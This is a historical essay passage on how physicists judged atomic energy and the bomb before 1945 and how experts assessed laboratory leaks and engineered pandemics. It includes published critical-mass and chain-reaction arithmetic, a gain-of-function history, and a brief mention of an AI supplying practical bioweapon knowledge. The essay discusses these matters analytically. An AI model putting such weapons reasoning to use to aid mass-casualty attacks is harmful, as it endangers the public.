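Einstein doubted the prospects for atomic energy for much the same reason as Rutherford had in 1933. When he visited Pittsburgh in December 1934, a newspaper reported that he had "spiked" the hope of atomic energy. On that visit he is usually said to have compared the attempt to shooting at birds in the dark in a place with few birds. Lawrence had also described the problem as one of marksmanship, but was less pessimistic about solving it. As late as 1938, H. C. Dickinson of the US National Bureau of Standards classed atomic energy as "possible, but unattainable practically", also because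 accelerators were so inefficient.

Niels Bohr's doubts came from theory. In January 1936 he proposed that a particle entering a heavy nucleus shares its energy among all the protons and neutrons, rather than simply knocking a piece out, and that nothing escapes until enough of that energy happens to collect in one place. He told the Royal Danish Academy that impacts far more violent than any then possible might make a whole nucleus explode, but would not provide usable energy. The more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, he said, "the remoter this goal seems to become". Bohr was the leading theorist of the atom and was describing the latest results. His picture of the nucleus was largely correct, and physicists needed it three years later to explain why uranium splits.

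Two scientists were more hopeful. In his 1935 Nobel Prize speech, Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted "transformations of an explosive character" that would spread as chemical chain reactions do. He reasoned that scientists who could build up and break down elements at will would presumably learn to cause these too. The Russian theorist Lev Landau also said what to look for. When asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he answered that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that if somebody found a reaction that is started by neutrons and "releases secondary neutrons, one is all set".

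Landau accepted all of Rutherford's evidence. He differed from Rutherford only in that he named the one discovery that would make this evidence irrelevant and did not guess whether that discovery would happen.

### Szilard's idea

Leo Szilard had been looking for that discovery for some months. In the traditional account, which Hargittai repeats in *Leo Szilard* (2023), the idea of a chain reaction came to him on that London street while he was thinking about the Times report of Rutherford's speech. Historians dispute the exact timing. Szilard recalled realizing that a large enough mass of an element that multiplied neutrons could produce power on an industrial scale and make atomic bombs. He did not know which element would do it.

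He applied for British patents from March 1934 and later assigned the important one to the Admiralty so that it would stay secret. The Patent Office published it in 1949. Anyone who reads it expecting the design of a bomb will be surprised by the physics. The main example is a chain with two kinds of link. A carbon nucleus absorbs a pair of neutrons stuck together (a dineutron) and releases a single neutron. A beryllium nucleus absorbs that neutron and releases another dineutron, and so on:

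carbon-12 + dineutron → carbon-13 + neutron

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + dineutron

The two steps together would release about 3.3 MeV, roughly a sixtieth of the energy from the fission of one uranium nucleus. But physicists have never found a dineutron that holds together. Even if one existed, each pair of steps would use up one dineutron and make one, so k could never be more than 1. The chain might continue but could not grow, and any loss of dineutrons would stop it.

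Szilard also suggested a growing chain reaction in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and releases two ordinary ones. Beryllium does react this way, but each reaction uses up about 1.67 MeV. If a 10 MeV neutron starts the chain, the two neutrons released have about 8.3 MeV between them, or 4.2 MeV each if they share it equally. Each can cause one more reaction, leaving four neutrons with about 1.25 MeV each. That is too little to cause another, so the chain stops after three reactions.

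Szilard came closer to describing a fission chain reaction in an early draft of his patent. In March 1934 he wrote that single neutrons alone could carry a chain reaction in elements with energy to release, and he named uranium and thorium. He chose them because both emit alpha particles, which is not what makes uranium fissile, and the passage was not in the patent that the Admiralty received. Szilard did not predict fission. In 1934 only the chemist Ida Noddack suggested it, in one sentence, and nobody followed it up.

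### Whether it was reasonable to dismiss Szilard

The historian Alex Wellerstein, who has studied Szilard's patent line by line, concludes that it would have been completely reasonable in 1934 or 1935 to dismiss it as too speculative. It depended on particles nobody had observed and an element nobody had found, and it was not clearly a design for a reactor, let alone a bomb. Wellerstein thinks Szilard had part of the right idea and was neither a crank nor quite a visionary. When physicists announced fission in 1939, Szilard was better prepared than almost anyone to see what it meant.

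A reader who had researched the patent for years objected at length in the comments on Wellerstein's essay, arguing in part that it was unfair to Szilard. Rutherford had proposed particles made of several neutrons in 1920, so there was a serious precedent for dineutrons. Inventors word their patents broadly on purpose. The atomic masses published at the time implied that the beryllium reaction would release energy, and Szilard relied on those measurements, which were wrong. Szilard even wrote in the patent that above a critical thickness of material he could "produce an explosion".

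His most important point is that other physicists could not have rejected the patent for its errors, because it was secret and they hadn't read it. He thinks they rejected the whole idea of atomic energy. He quotes the scientist Henry Tizard, who reportedly asked Szilard whether he really thought "that the universe was made in this way".

Wellerstein answered that his critic was picking out what Szilard got right and ignoring what he got wrong. That is a good reply about the patent, but it doesn't answer the point about Tizard. Whether a dismissal would have been reasonable is a separate question from whether the people who dismissed Szilard had reasons. A physicist who had studied the details could have found several real faults. Tizard's remark, if he made it, contains no such criticism and resembles Millikan's confidence in the creator's handiwork.

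I think Szilard is better judged by his core idea than by his patent. The idea was a conditional, much like Landau's: if some element gives off more neutrons than it absorbs, a chain reaction is possible. That was correct, and it did not depend on dineutrons. A physicist could have looked for such an element by putting one element after another in front of a neutron source and counting the neutrons that came out. According to Hargittai, Szilard never managed a systematic search because he lacked the money. Critics in 1934 could reasonably doubt that the search would succeed, but refusing to look is much harder to defend, given how little the search would have cost and how much depended on it.

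### Why nobody expected a nucleus to split

The search might well have succeeded. From 1934 Fermi's group in Rome was firing neutrons at uranium and, without knowing it, splitting nuclei. They believed they were making elements heavier than uranium, and Fermi received a Nobel Prize in December 1938 partly for this supposed discovery. Two of his collaborators later suggested that fission could have been discovered as early as 1935.

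Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, explains why physicists missed it. They believed that a neutron could not make a nucleus throw out anything heavier than an alpha particle. They had never seen an exception, and they had a theory that explained why. A fragment leaving a nucleus has to get through an electrical barrier, and its chance of doing so falls steeply as the product of the charges of the two pieces rises. For an alpha particle leaving uranium, that product is 2 × 90, or 180. For two equal halves, it is 46 × 46, or 2,116. Under this theory and the accepted picture of nuclear reactions, an equal split would be 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as probable as the emission of an alpha particle.

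The rule against splitting was calculated from a successful theory and agreed with every experiment so far. No critic of Szilard had a better-supported reason for doubt. The rule was wrong because it assumed that the neutron strikes one piece of the nucleus and leaves the rest undisturbed, an assumption few people thought to question. At Christmas 1938, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the whole nucleus can wobble like a drop of liquid and pinch in two.

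One chemist, Ida Noddack of Germany, questioned the conclusion in 1934, pointing out that Fermi had not ruled out the possibility that uranium was breaking into several large pieces. Fermi knew of her suggestion and did nothing about it. Emilio Segrè, who had worked with him, said in a 1967 interview that this may have been because people no longer trusted Noddack and her husband, who had once wrongly claimed to have discovered an element. She had offered no theory of how a nucleus could break up, but an experiment could have tested her suggestion within weeks. Frisch did one in less than two weeks once he had a reason to.

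By 1936 physicists could also have estimated the two quantities that matter most for a bomb, had they asked what would happen if uranium split. The formula for nuclear masses that Carl von Weizsäcker, Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher had worked out implied that splitting a uranium nucleus would release about 200 MeV. It also implied that the split would free some neutrons, because middle-sized nuclei need a smaller proportion of neutrons than uranium does. Pearson says that nobody seems to have recognized how much energy fission would release until after it was discovered.

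### Evidence and incredulity

The doubters did better on protons than their reputation suggests, and worse on everything else. Rutherford's arithmetic, Einstein's comparison with shooting birds and Dickinson's complaint about accelerators all rest on the same correct measurements, which support the claim that nobody would get power by firing charged particles at nuclei. Those measurements have no bearing on neutrons, so anyone who used them after 1932 to rule out atomic energy altogether was going beyond the evidence. Bohr also went beyond his evidence, though he knew about neutrons and spoke only of how things seemed. Millikan's claim that the universe was foolproof and Tizard's question only expressed incredulity. The rule against nuclei splitting was false, although physicists had good reasons to believe it.

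A physicist who doubted Szilard in 1934 therefore had fairly good grounds, like Hume's prince, as long as he only doubted. Every scheme that anyone had proposed either failed when the numbers were worked out or needed something undiscovered. But he knew that nuclei held the energy and that a particle existed which could enter any nucleus without being repelled by its charge, and he knew of no law that forbade a nucleus from releasing two neutrons after absorbing one. He could defensibly call atomic energy improbable within his lifetime, but to call the chance negligible he would have needed something like the cosmic-ray argument, and the nearest thing he had was Rutherford's remark about the ancient planet.

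Between 1903 and 1938, atomic energy moved from level 1 to level 2 on the five-level scale, and physicists had some of what level 3 required. They had observed neutrons entering nuclei and transforming them. But they had not knowingly observed fission, the one reaction a chain reaction required, so they could not measure k. A critic who said in November 1938 that no mechanism had been demonstrated would have been right.

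## What physicists knew and doubted after fission, 1939 to 1945

On 21 December 1938 Leo Szilard gave up on the chain reaction and wrote to the British Admiralty asking it to withdraw his secret patent. He had just finished experiments on indium, an element that had once looked promising, and found nothing in it that could keep a reaction going. He did not know that Hahn and Strassmann had discovered a few days earlier that neutrons split uranium. He heard about this in January, and on the 26th he cabled London to disregard the letter, as Badash and colleagues record.

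By the end of April 1939 physicists had observed and measured each part of the process he had been looking for, which is level 3 on the five-level scale.

### Measuring fission

On 3 January 1939, Otto Frisch told Niels Bohr that the uranium nucleus could split. Bohr said "Oh, what fools we have been!" and sailed for America a few days later with the news. By the middle of the month, Frisch had detected the two fragments of the nucleus flying apart. A group at Columbia University in New York did the same on 25 January, and laboratories in Washington, Baltimore, Berkeley and Paris soon followed. The Columbia physicists measured about 175 MeV in the motion of the fragments and attributed another 25 MeV to radiation emitted afterwards. The total matched the 200 MeV that physicists could have calculated from the mass formula of 1936.

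John Dunning of the Columbia group wrote in his notebook that night, "Here is real atomic energy!" The next day he added that any neutrons from the splitting would be "highly important". Without neutrons, one fission could not trigger another, and Rutherford's argument about wasted protons would apply to uranium too.

Neutrons from fission are hard to detect because the experimenter has to distinguish them from the many more he fires at the uranium. Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn solved this by using a source that gave off only slow neutrons, so any fast ones had to come from the uranium. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium for the source. He and Zinn saw the fast neutrons on 3 March 1939. Enrico Fermi, who had moved to Columbia from Rome, also found neutrons from fission with a different experiment, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published the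 discovery first.

Counting the neutrons released per fission was harder. The Columbia groups estimated about two, and in April the French estimated 3.5. The true value is about 2.5.

### Why the count mattered so much

Some of the neutrons from each fission escape through the surface of the uranium, and other nuclei absorb some without splitting. If each fission releases ν neutrons and a share f of them go on to cause another fission, then k, the number of new fissions per fission, is

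k = ν × f

For the reaction to sustain itself, k must be at least 1, so f must be at least 1/ν. If uranium released only one neutron per fission, the reaction could never grow, even if every neutron caused another fission. With the Columbia figure of 2, half the neutrons must cause another fission, which made a chain reaction look only barely possible. The French figure of 3.5 lowers the requirement to 29%, and the true figure puts it at 40%.

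Once k is above 1, the reaction grows by compounding. When k is 2, the 80th generation uses up about half a kilogram of uranium. With smaller values of k, that generation is very different:

| k | Fissions in the 80th generation | Energy released in that generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0002 on average | The reaction has died out |
| 1 | 1 | 200 MeV, far too little to feel |
| 1.5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | About the same as a gram of TNT |
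| 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | About the same as 9,000 tons of TNT |

A reaction with k = 1.5 would match the last row after 137 generations, but the energy it releases might blow the uranium apart before then. When k is 2, stopping ten generations early cuts the explosion to about a thousandth of its size. So a physicist in 1939 could accept that a chain reaction was possible and still doubt that it would make a bomb.

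In an interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Edward Teller recalled Szilard explaining the doubling in a chain reaction to him at the very end of January 1939, when nobody yet knew whether fission released any neutrons. Teller remembered that fifty doublings would be enough to use up most of a chunk of uranium. Fifty doublings use up less than half a microgram and release the energy of about nine grams of TNT. The slip is small, but nearly all the energy is released in the last thirty doublings, which Teller left out.

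The neutron count also persuaded governments to take fission seriously. After the French published their figure on 22 April 1939, George Thomson, a physicist in London, warned the British authorities, and two German chemists wrote to their War Office about a possible explosive. By that summer the German army had an office for nuclear research, although the officer in charge had sceptical superiors. The French figure was 40% too high, so governments were responding partly to an error, though it led them towards the right conclusion.

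### When Fermi said "Nuts!"

In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares go straight from Szilard's idea of a chain reaction in September 1933 to the exchange with Rabi and Fermi, without giving a new date or mentioning fission. They write that Fermi would have let the world know about it, including Germany's "new chancellor", Adolf Hitler. A reader would naturally conclude that Fermi scoffed at the idea in about 1933.

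Szilard (1968) describes his conversation with Fermi about chain reactions in *Reminiscences*, which his editors transcribed from tapes he made in about 1960. He says Fermi had already talked about chain reactions at a physics conference in Washington, which opened on 26 January 1939. After the conversation, Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie about secrecy in a letter dated 2 February. The conversation therefore took place in the week between, when Hitler had been in power for about six years, and Badash and colleagues put it at around 1 February. By then physicists in several countries had seen uranium split and knew how much energy it released. They did not know whether it also released neutrons, and Szilard and Zinn's experiment to find out was still a month away.

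Szilard had asked Rabi to tell Fermi that fission probably released neutrons, that this might lead to bombs, and that physicists should therefore keep quiet about it. Fermi answered the whole message with "Nuts!", which historians generally read as a response to the request for secrecy. He then conceded a remote possibility, which he put at 10 percent, that fission released neutrons and that someone could make a chain reaction with them.

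It isn't clear whether Fermi's 10 percent was for the release of neutrons alone or for the whole chain reaction. If it was for the neutrons, he was wrong about something that he and others measured within weeks.

Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, writes that Fermi quickly saw the possibilities of fission and, by one account, estimated how big a hole a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan. Fermi then decided that such an explosion would not happen, because a splitting nucleus seemed unlikely to release enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. This fits the explanation that Szilard remembered, but Weart cites no letter or notebook for Fermi's reasoning and may have relied on Szilard for it.

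Yudkowsky and Soares complain that Fermi's defenders invent reasons for his doubts about a chain reaction. They are right about their example, the argument that the Earth had never exploded, because neither Szilard nor the historians attribute it to Fermi, although Frisch did reason that way in 1939. But their supplement leaves out the reason Szilard and Weart do record, that Fermi expected too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.

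It was not an especially good reason. Szilard had seen at once that the halves of a uranium nucleus would have more neutrons than nuclei of their size normally hold, and concluded that they must emit some. But the halves could also lose the surplus by turning neutrons into protons, as happens with most of it. Nobody could be sure without an experiment that any neutrons were emitted. Still, Fermi's estimate of 10 percent looks low. To his credit, he set up the experiment himself. On 24 February, before any result was in, a news agency quoted him saying that a chain reaction was certainly possible.

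Rabi's objection, that 10 percent is not remote if people may die of it, was about how to respond to Fermi's estimate. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. Fermi could have been right about the 10 percent and still wrong to do nothing about it. The story therefore better illustrates how to treat a small chance of disaster than how experts find true things absurd.

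The supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares also says that Fermi lost the argument over secrecy, which is only half right. In March 1939 he agreed to hold back the Columbia papers because the majority wanted to, but after the French published theirs he insisted on publishing, and the Columbia papers came out in April. He lost in 1940, after he and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing many of them. When Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper and, by Szilard's account, "really thought that this was absurd", but the head of the department sided with Szilard. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption inaccurately, concluded that it was too high, and gave up on carbon. Weart thinks the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published.

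Whether Fermi remained a sceptic almost until his reactor ran in December 1942 depends on what he was sceptical about. In *Fermi and Szilard*, Byers (2002) says it took Fermi two years to believe that anyone could build a bomb. She quotes the physicist Mark Oliphant, who visited him in the spring of 1941 and found that he "had no interest in atomic bombs" and wanted to know only whether a reactor would work. But Fermi spent three years building one trial reactor after another, so he did not think chain reactions were absurd.

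### Oppenheimer's proof and Frisch's deposits

Luis Alvarez, a young physicist at Berkeley, learned of fission from the *San Francisco Chronicle*. When he told Robert Oppenheimer, the leading theorist there, Oppenheimer offered a proof that it was impossible, based on the electrical barrier that had kept physicists from expecting fission.

A few hours later Alvarez had the pulses from splitting uranium on an oscilloscope, and Oppenheimer came to look. Within minutes Oppenheimer suggested that splitting uranium should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about power stations and bombs. Badash and colleagues take this account from Alvarez's recollection, but Oppenheimer's letters support the last part. In February he wrote to a colleague that a ten-centimetre cube of uranium deuteride "might very well blow itself to hell".

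Alvarez was not surprised that Oppenheimer changed his mind, because he expected that of a good physicist. Oppenheimer changed it quickly partly because he had made a definite claim, that fission could not happen, and the screen showed that it did.

Otto Frisch had named fission and was among the first to see it, but he at first doubted that it could start a chain reaction. When Christian Møller, a colleague in Copenhagen, suggested that it might, Frisch reasoned that if neutrons from one fission could set off others, uranium ore deposits would have blown up long ago. Because the deposits were still there, he concluded that there must be too few neutrons for a chain reaction.

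Frisch was nearly right about the deposits. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs slow neutrons without splitting, and ore contains plenty of other material that absorbs them too. But his argument, like Rutherford's about the ancient planet, does not apply to purified uranium or uranium surrounded with graphite. Frisch later saw this, and a year after dismissing the chain reaction he helped work out how to build the bomb.

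### Bohr and the rare isotope

In February 1939 Bohr suggested that slow neutrons were splitting only uranium-235, a form, or isotope, that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. He was right, but it took a year for anyone to separate enough to check. Uranium-235 behaves almost identically to the common isotope in chemical reactions and is only about 1% lighter, so separating the two is extremely laborious.

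On 16 April, at Princeton, Bohr and several other physicists discussed whether anyone could make a bomb. Bohr said no, because he thought it preposterous to expect to separate enough uranium-235. "It would take the entire efforts of a country," he said. About two weeks later, at a meeting of the American Physical Society, he insisted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around the laboratory. He had not changed his mind, since he still doubted that anyone could produce enough uranium-235 to build a bomb.

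Bohr was nearly right about the effort a bomb would require, and wrong only in assuming that no country would make it. The United States later spent about two billion dollars on the bomb and separated uranium on an industrial scale at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

Joliot-Curie's group had similar doubts and expected nuclear power long before a bomb. Weart calls this view entirely correct for the bomb people then had in mind, a mass of ordinary uranium weighing tons. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, and Frederick Lindemann of Oxford usually disagreed with each other, but both thought a bomb could not be made. Lindemann had his friend Winston Churchill pass his view on to the air minister. When the war began in September, British physicists had plenty of other work, and uranium research nearly stopped.

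People who believed in the bomb also made mistakes. In May 1939 William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole in the earth 100 miles across. That was false, and readers were right to doubt it.

In May 1940, *Scientific American* tried to calm worried readers with J. Harrington's article "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". A later blog post, also called *Don't Worry*, quotes much of it. Harrington described a French experiment on a large mass of uranium under water. The neutrons from fission were too fast to cause many more fissions, so their number dwindled and the reaction died out. The French researchers warned that this might be true only under the conditions of their experiment. Harrington reported the warning but added that most scientists thought the result "very likely true in general".

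The experiment and the warning were both sound. The blog post explains why the reassurance failed. Evidence that something does not happen under one set of conditions is reassuring only if nobody can change the conditions, or if the result also holds under the new ones. Engineers could change them by slowing the neutrons or using a different isotope. By the time the article appeared, Fermi had already found that graphite would slow the neutrons, and two physicists in Birmingham had worked out what would happen with the other isotope.

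### Six hundred grams

The two were Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, a German theorist who was also a refugee. In 1939 Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest lump in which a chain reaction keeps going, without putting numbers into it. He had hesitated to publish, but went ahead because he was convinced that ordinary uranium would not explode and that nobody was likely to separate the rare kind, uranium-235. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch asked him in about February 1940 what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235.

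Frisch and Peierls (1940), in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, worked it out in a few lines. They assumed 2.3 neutrons per fission, a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, and a target area of 10⁻²³ square centimetres for each nucleus. A cubic centimetre then holds about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei, and a neutron travels on average

1 ÷ (3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 cm

before it hits one. The critical radius comes out at 0.8 times this distance, or 2.1 cm. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams, less than a bag of sugar. They suggested a kilogram for a bomb and expected an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, which would probably destroy the centre of a big city.

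Frisch and Peierls estimated a critical mass far below the actual figure of about 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235. In their formula, the critical radius shrinks as the target area grows, and the mass depends on the cube of the radius, so an error in the target area becomes a much larger error in the mass. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) nevertheless finds their analysis fundamentally sound. They were right that pure uranium-235 would explode and that an aeroplane could carry the amount needed, which others had imagined would be tons.

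The Frisch–Peierls memorandum rescued the British project and helped revive the American one. It underestimated how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and this was the second time an error had made the bomb look easier to build than it was. If Frisch and Peierls had known the true figure, Tizard could have replied, much as Bohr would have, that separating that much was out of the question.

It is debatable whether Frisch and Peierls had reached level 4, where measurements show whether the whole process would run, because one of their most important numbers was a guess. The MAUD committee, which took up their idea in Britain, had better measurements by the summer of 1941. It reported that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would make a bomb as powerful as 1,800 tons of TNT. Anyone who read the report and still thought the bomb impossible would have had to dispute a measurement. That autumn Oliphant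 returned to the United States and told physicists there what Frisch and Peierls had found.

### Chicago, New Mexico and Farm Hall

On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team started the first human-made self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago. Its k was barely above 1, so Fermi could control it and shut it off. Badash and colleagues write that the experiment made physicists confident that no law of nature was likely to forbid the bomb. On 16 July 1945, the Americans exploded one in the New Mexico desert with a force of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT. The chain reaction therefore reached level 5, the completed event, in 1942, and the bomb reached it in 1945.

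When Werner Heisenberg heard on 6 August 1945 that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, he said he did not believe the bomb had anything to do with uranium. He suspected it was a new chemical explosive with a misleading name. Heisenberg was a founder of quantum mechanics and the leading theorist of the German uranium project. The British were holding him and nine other German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recording their conversations.

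When Heisenberg heard that an atomic bomb had been dropped on Hiroshima, he did not believe it at first. He had known about fission for more than six years and had been trying to build a reactor, so he had no doubt that fission could release large amounts of energy. But he thought a bomb would need something like a ton or more of pure uranium-235, and he could not imagine anyone separating that much. Later reports that evening persuaded him that the news was true. About a week later he gave his colleagues a calculation that put the mass in kilograms, though he could have done it at any time since 1939.

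Seeing fission demonstrated changed Oppenheimer's mind in hours, while Heisenberg accepted fission but doubted the bomb until after a city had been destroyed. The difference was that the pulses on Alvarez's screen directly contradicted Oppenheimer's proof, while nothing anyone saw in a laboratory in 1939 contradicted Bohr's estimate of the effort a bomb would take or Heisenberg's estimate of the mass it would need. A careful sceptic who asked to see the process first would have accepted fission in January 1939 and the release of neutrons in March. He could still have thought the bomb impracticable, as Bohr and Tizard did, until somebody put numbers into Peierls's formula.

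## Engineered pandemics before and after COVID-19

Reports from Hiroshima eventually convinced even Werner Heisenberg that the atomic bomb was real. COVID-19 has not settled the argument about engineered pandemics in the same way, although people often cite it as if it had. Almost seven years after the first known cases, scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, and a laboratory origin would not mean that anyone had altered it.

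People tend to confuse four claims about pandemics. The first is that a natural pathogen could escape from a laboratory studying it. The second is that a pathogen altered by researchers could escape. The third is that someone could release a pathogen on purpose, altered or not. The fourth is that a pathogen could kill nearly everybody, however it got out. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others, since pathogens have escaped from laboratories many times but no disease has ever come close to killing everybody.

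### Laboratory accidents before 2020

The best-documented laboratory leaks involved SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people before the epidemic ended in July 2003. Within a year, researchers in three cities had caught the virus at work. A student in Singapore and a scientist in Taipei infected nobody else. In Beijing, two researchers at the national virology institute fell ill, seven more people caught the virus outside the laboratory, and one researcher's mother died. Health officials stopped the spread by tracing and isolating contacts, which worked because people with SARS mostly pass it on when they are visibly ill.

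In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, found that explanation plausible in the 1980s. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and Meselson took a team to the city. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak. The case showed that a government could run a weapons programme in breach of a treaty and hide an accident for thirteen years. But anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so a leak can't start a pandemic.

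The H1N1 type of influenza, which had vanished from people in 1957, caused a pandemic in 1977. It reappeared in north-eastern China in May of that year and then in the Soviet Union, and it mostly made young people ill, because older people had some immunity from earlier exposure. Influenza viruses pick up copying errors as they spread, so a strain that had been circulating since 1950 should have changed a great deal, but this one was almost identical to strains collected that year. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* infers that it had been in storage until about a year before it was detected, and that it most likely escaped through a laboratory accident or a trial of a live vaccine, which contains a weakened virus.

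In the Bulletin of the World Health Organization in 1978, Chinese scientists denied that the strain had escaped from a laboratory, on the grounds that the laboratories concerned had never kept it or had not worked with it for a long time. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* now treats an accidental release as established, while *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* points out that nobody has confirmed it. The genetic evidence that the strain had been stored in a freezer is very hard to explain away, but nobody knows whose freezer it was.

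Many but not all samples of the 1977 virus also had a trait typical of weakened vaccine strains. If the pandemic started from such a strain, it would count as engineered, because people had deliberately altered the virus, although they did so to make it milder. That possibility makes 1977 at least as good a candidate for an engineered pandemic as COVID-19. Estimates of the deaths vary widely, and a common one is 700,000.

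### The dispute over H5N1

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in mammals. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes how Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. Both groups worked with ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, mostly from birds, but it hardly ever spread between people.

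Both groups wanted to know which changes in wild viruses health officials should watch for. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, feared that the details would help somebody make a weapon and asked the journals to hold the papers back. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, influenza researchers agreed in early 2012 to stop such gain-of-function work (experiments that give a pathogen a new ability) for 60 days, and the pause lasted more than eight months. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Both papers came out that year.

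By then Fouchier had said that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The experiments therefore showed that an altered H5N1 could spread between mammals, but not whether it would spread among people or how many it would kill. *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an editorial looking back on the dispute, calls the potential consequences of a contagious H5N1 "disastrous", a common view on both sides. They disagreed about whether the experiments made that disaster more or less likely.

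Accidents reopened the question in 2014. That summer, American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and H5N1, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington. In October the government stopped funding new experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. It replaced this pause with a review process in December 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous work of this kind.

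Before COVID-19, the escape of an altered virus was at level 3 on the five-level scale. Laboratories had altered a dangerous virus so that it spread more easily, and pathogens had escaped from laboratories, but no virus altered to be more dangerous was known to have escaped and started an outbreak.

### Who expected a catastrophe, and who doubted it

In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked people at a conference on global catastrophes to guess the chances of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these medians for pandemics:

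| The single biggest pandemic of its kind | Kills at least 1 million | Kills at least 1 billion | Kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Natural | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The participants thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but that an engineered one was forty times as likely to kill everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The survey was informal, they left out blank answers (some of which may have meant zero), and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most. Still, participants who saw a 30% chance of an engineered pandemic killing a million people were not dismissing the danger. Twelve years later a pandemic killed more than a million people, and nobody can yet say for certain whether it was natural or engineered.

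The best-known doubters had studied weapons rather than accidents. Milton Leitenberg, an American arms-control researcher, argued in a 2005 study for the US Army War College that officials had greatly exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism. He found that terrorist groups had achieved almost nothing with germs and that the number of countries with weapons programmes had fallen. He knew what a state could do with such weapons, and later co-wrote a long history of the Soviet programme.

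Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explained the failures in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Much of what biologists know comes from practice and isn't written in papers, such as how to keep a culture alive or how to tell that a batch has gone wrong. They learn it slowly from one another, which is harder in a secret programme that keeps its teams apart. She compared the Soviet and American programmes, which had thousands of staff and still struggled, with smaller efforts that produced much less. One of the smaller efforts was run by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists. It tried anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s and killed nobody with either, then turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway.

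Aum is close to the cult Michael Nielsen imagines asking a superintelligence to design a virus, and its failure explains why his scenario needs the superintelligence. The main barrier Ouagrham-Gormley identifies would be much lower if an AI system could supply the practical knowledge as well as the design, but not if that knowledge can't be put into words.

Her argument is also about people who lack experience, but the FBI concluded that the person who posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people, was a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory. The barrier she describes does not prevent accidents either, because the laboratories with the expertise to alter a virus could also release it by mistake.

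In a series of blog posts on exaggerated risks, the philosopher David Thorstad challenged the claim that an engineered pandemic might end humanity, particularly Toby Ord's estimate of a one in thirty chance within a century. He argues that the pathogen would have to be extremely contagious and extremely deadly, spread widely before anyone noticed, get past every countermeasure and reach people in remote places. Few groups, he adds, have ever wanted to kill everyone, and those that did weren't capable of it. He also complains that people who give high estimates publish little argument for them. Some of them could answer, as Nielsen does, that the details are dangerous.

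Someone could agree with all three writers and still expect an accident to kill millions. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had tried to cover both attacks and accidents in a single prediction. The Long Now Foundation, which hosts the wager on it, gives the wording in *12 long bets and predictions about 02020*: "A bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The event had to fall within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. In a passage quoted in Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other*, Rees defined bioerror as something with the same effect as a terror attack that comes from "inadvertence rather than evil intent". In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against the prediction. He thought that prophets of doom overrate both the number of people who want to commit mass murder and the ease of doing it, which is a reason to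 doubt bioterror but gives little reason to doubt bioerror.

### How people treated the laboratory leak in 2020 and 2021

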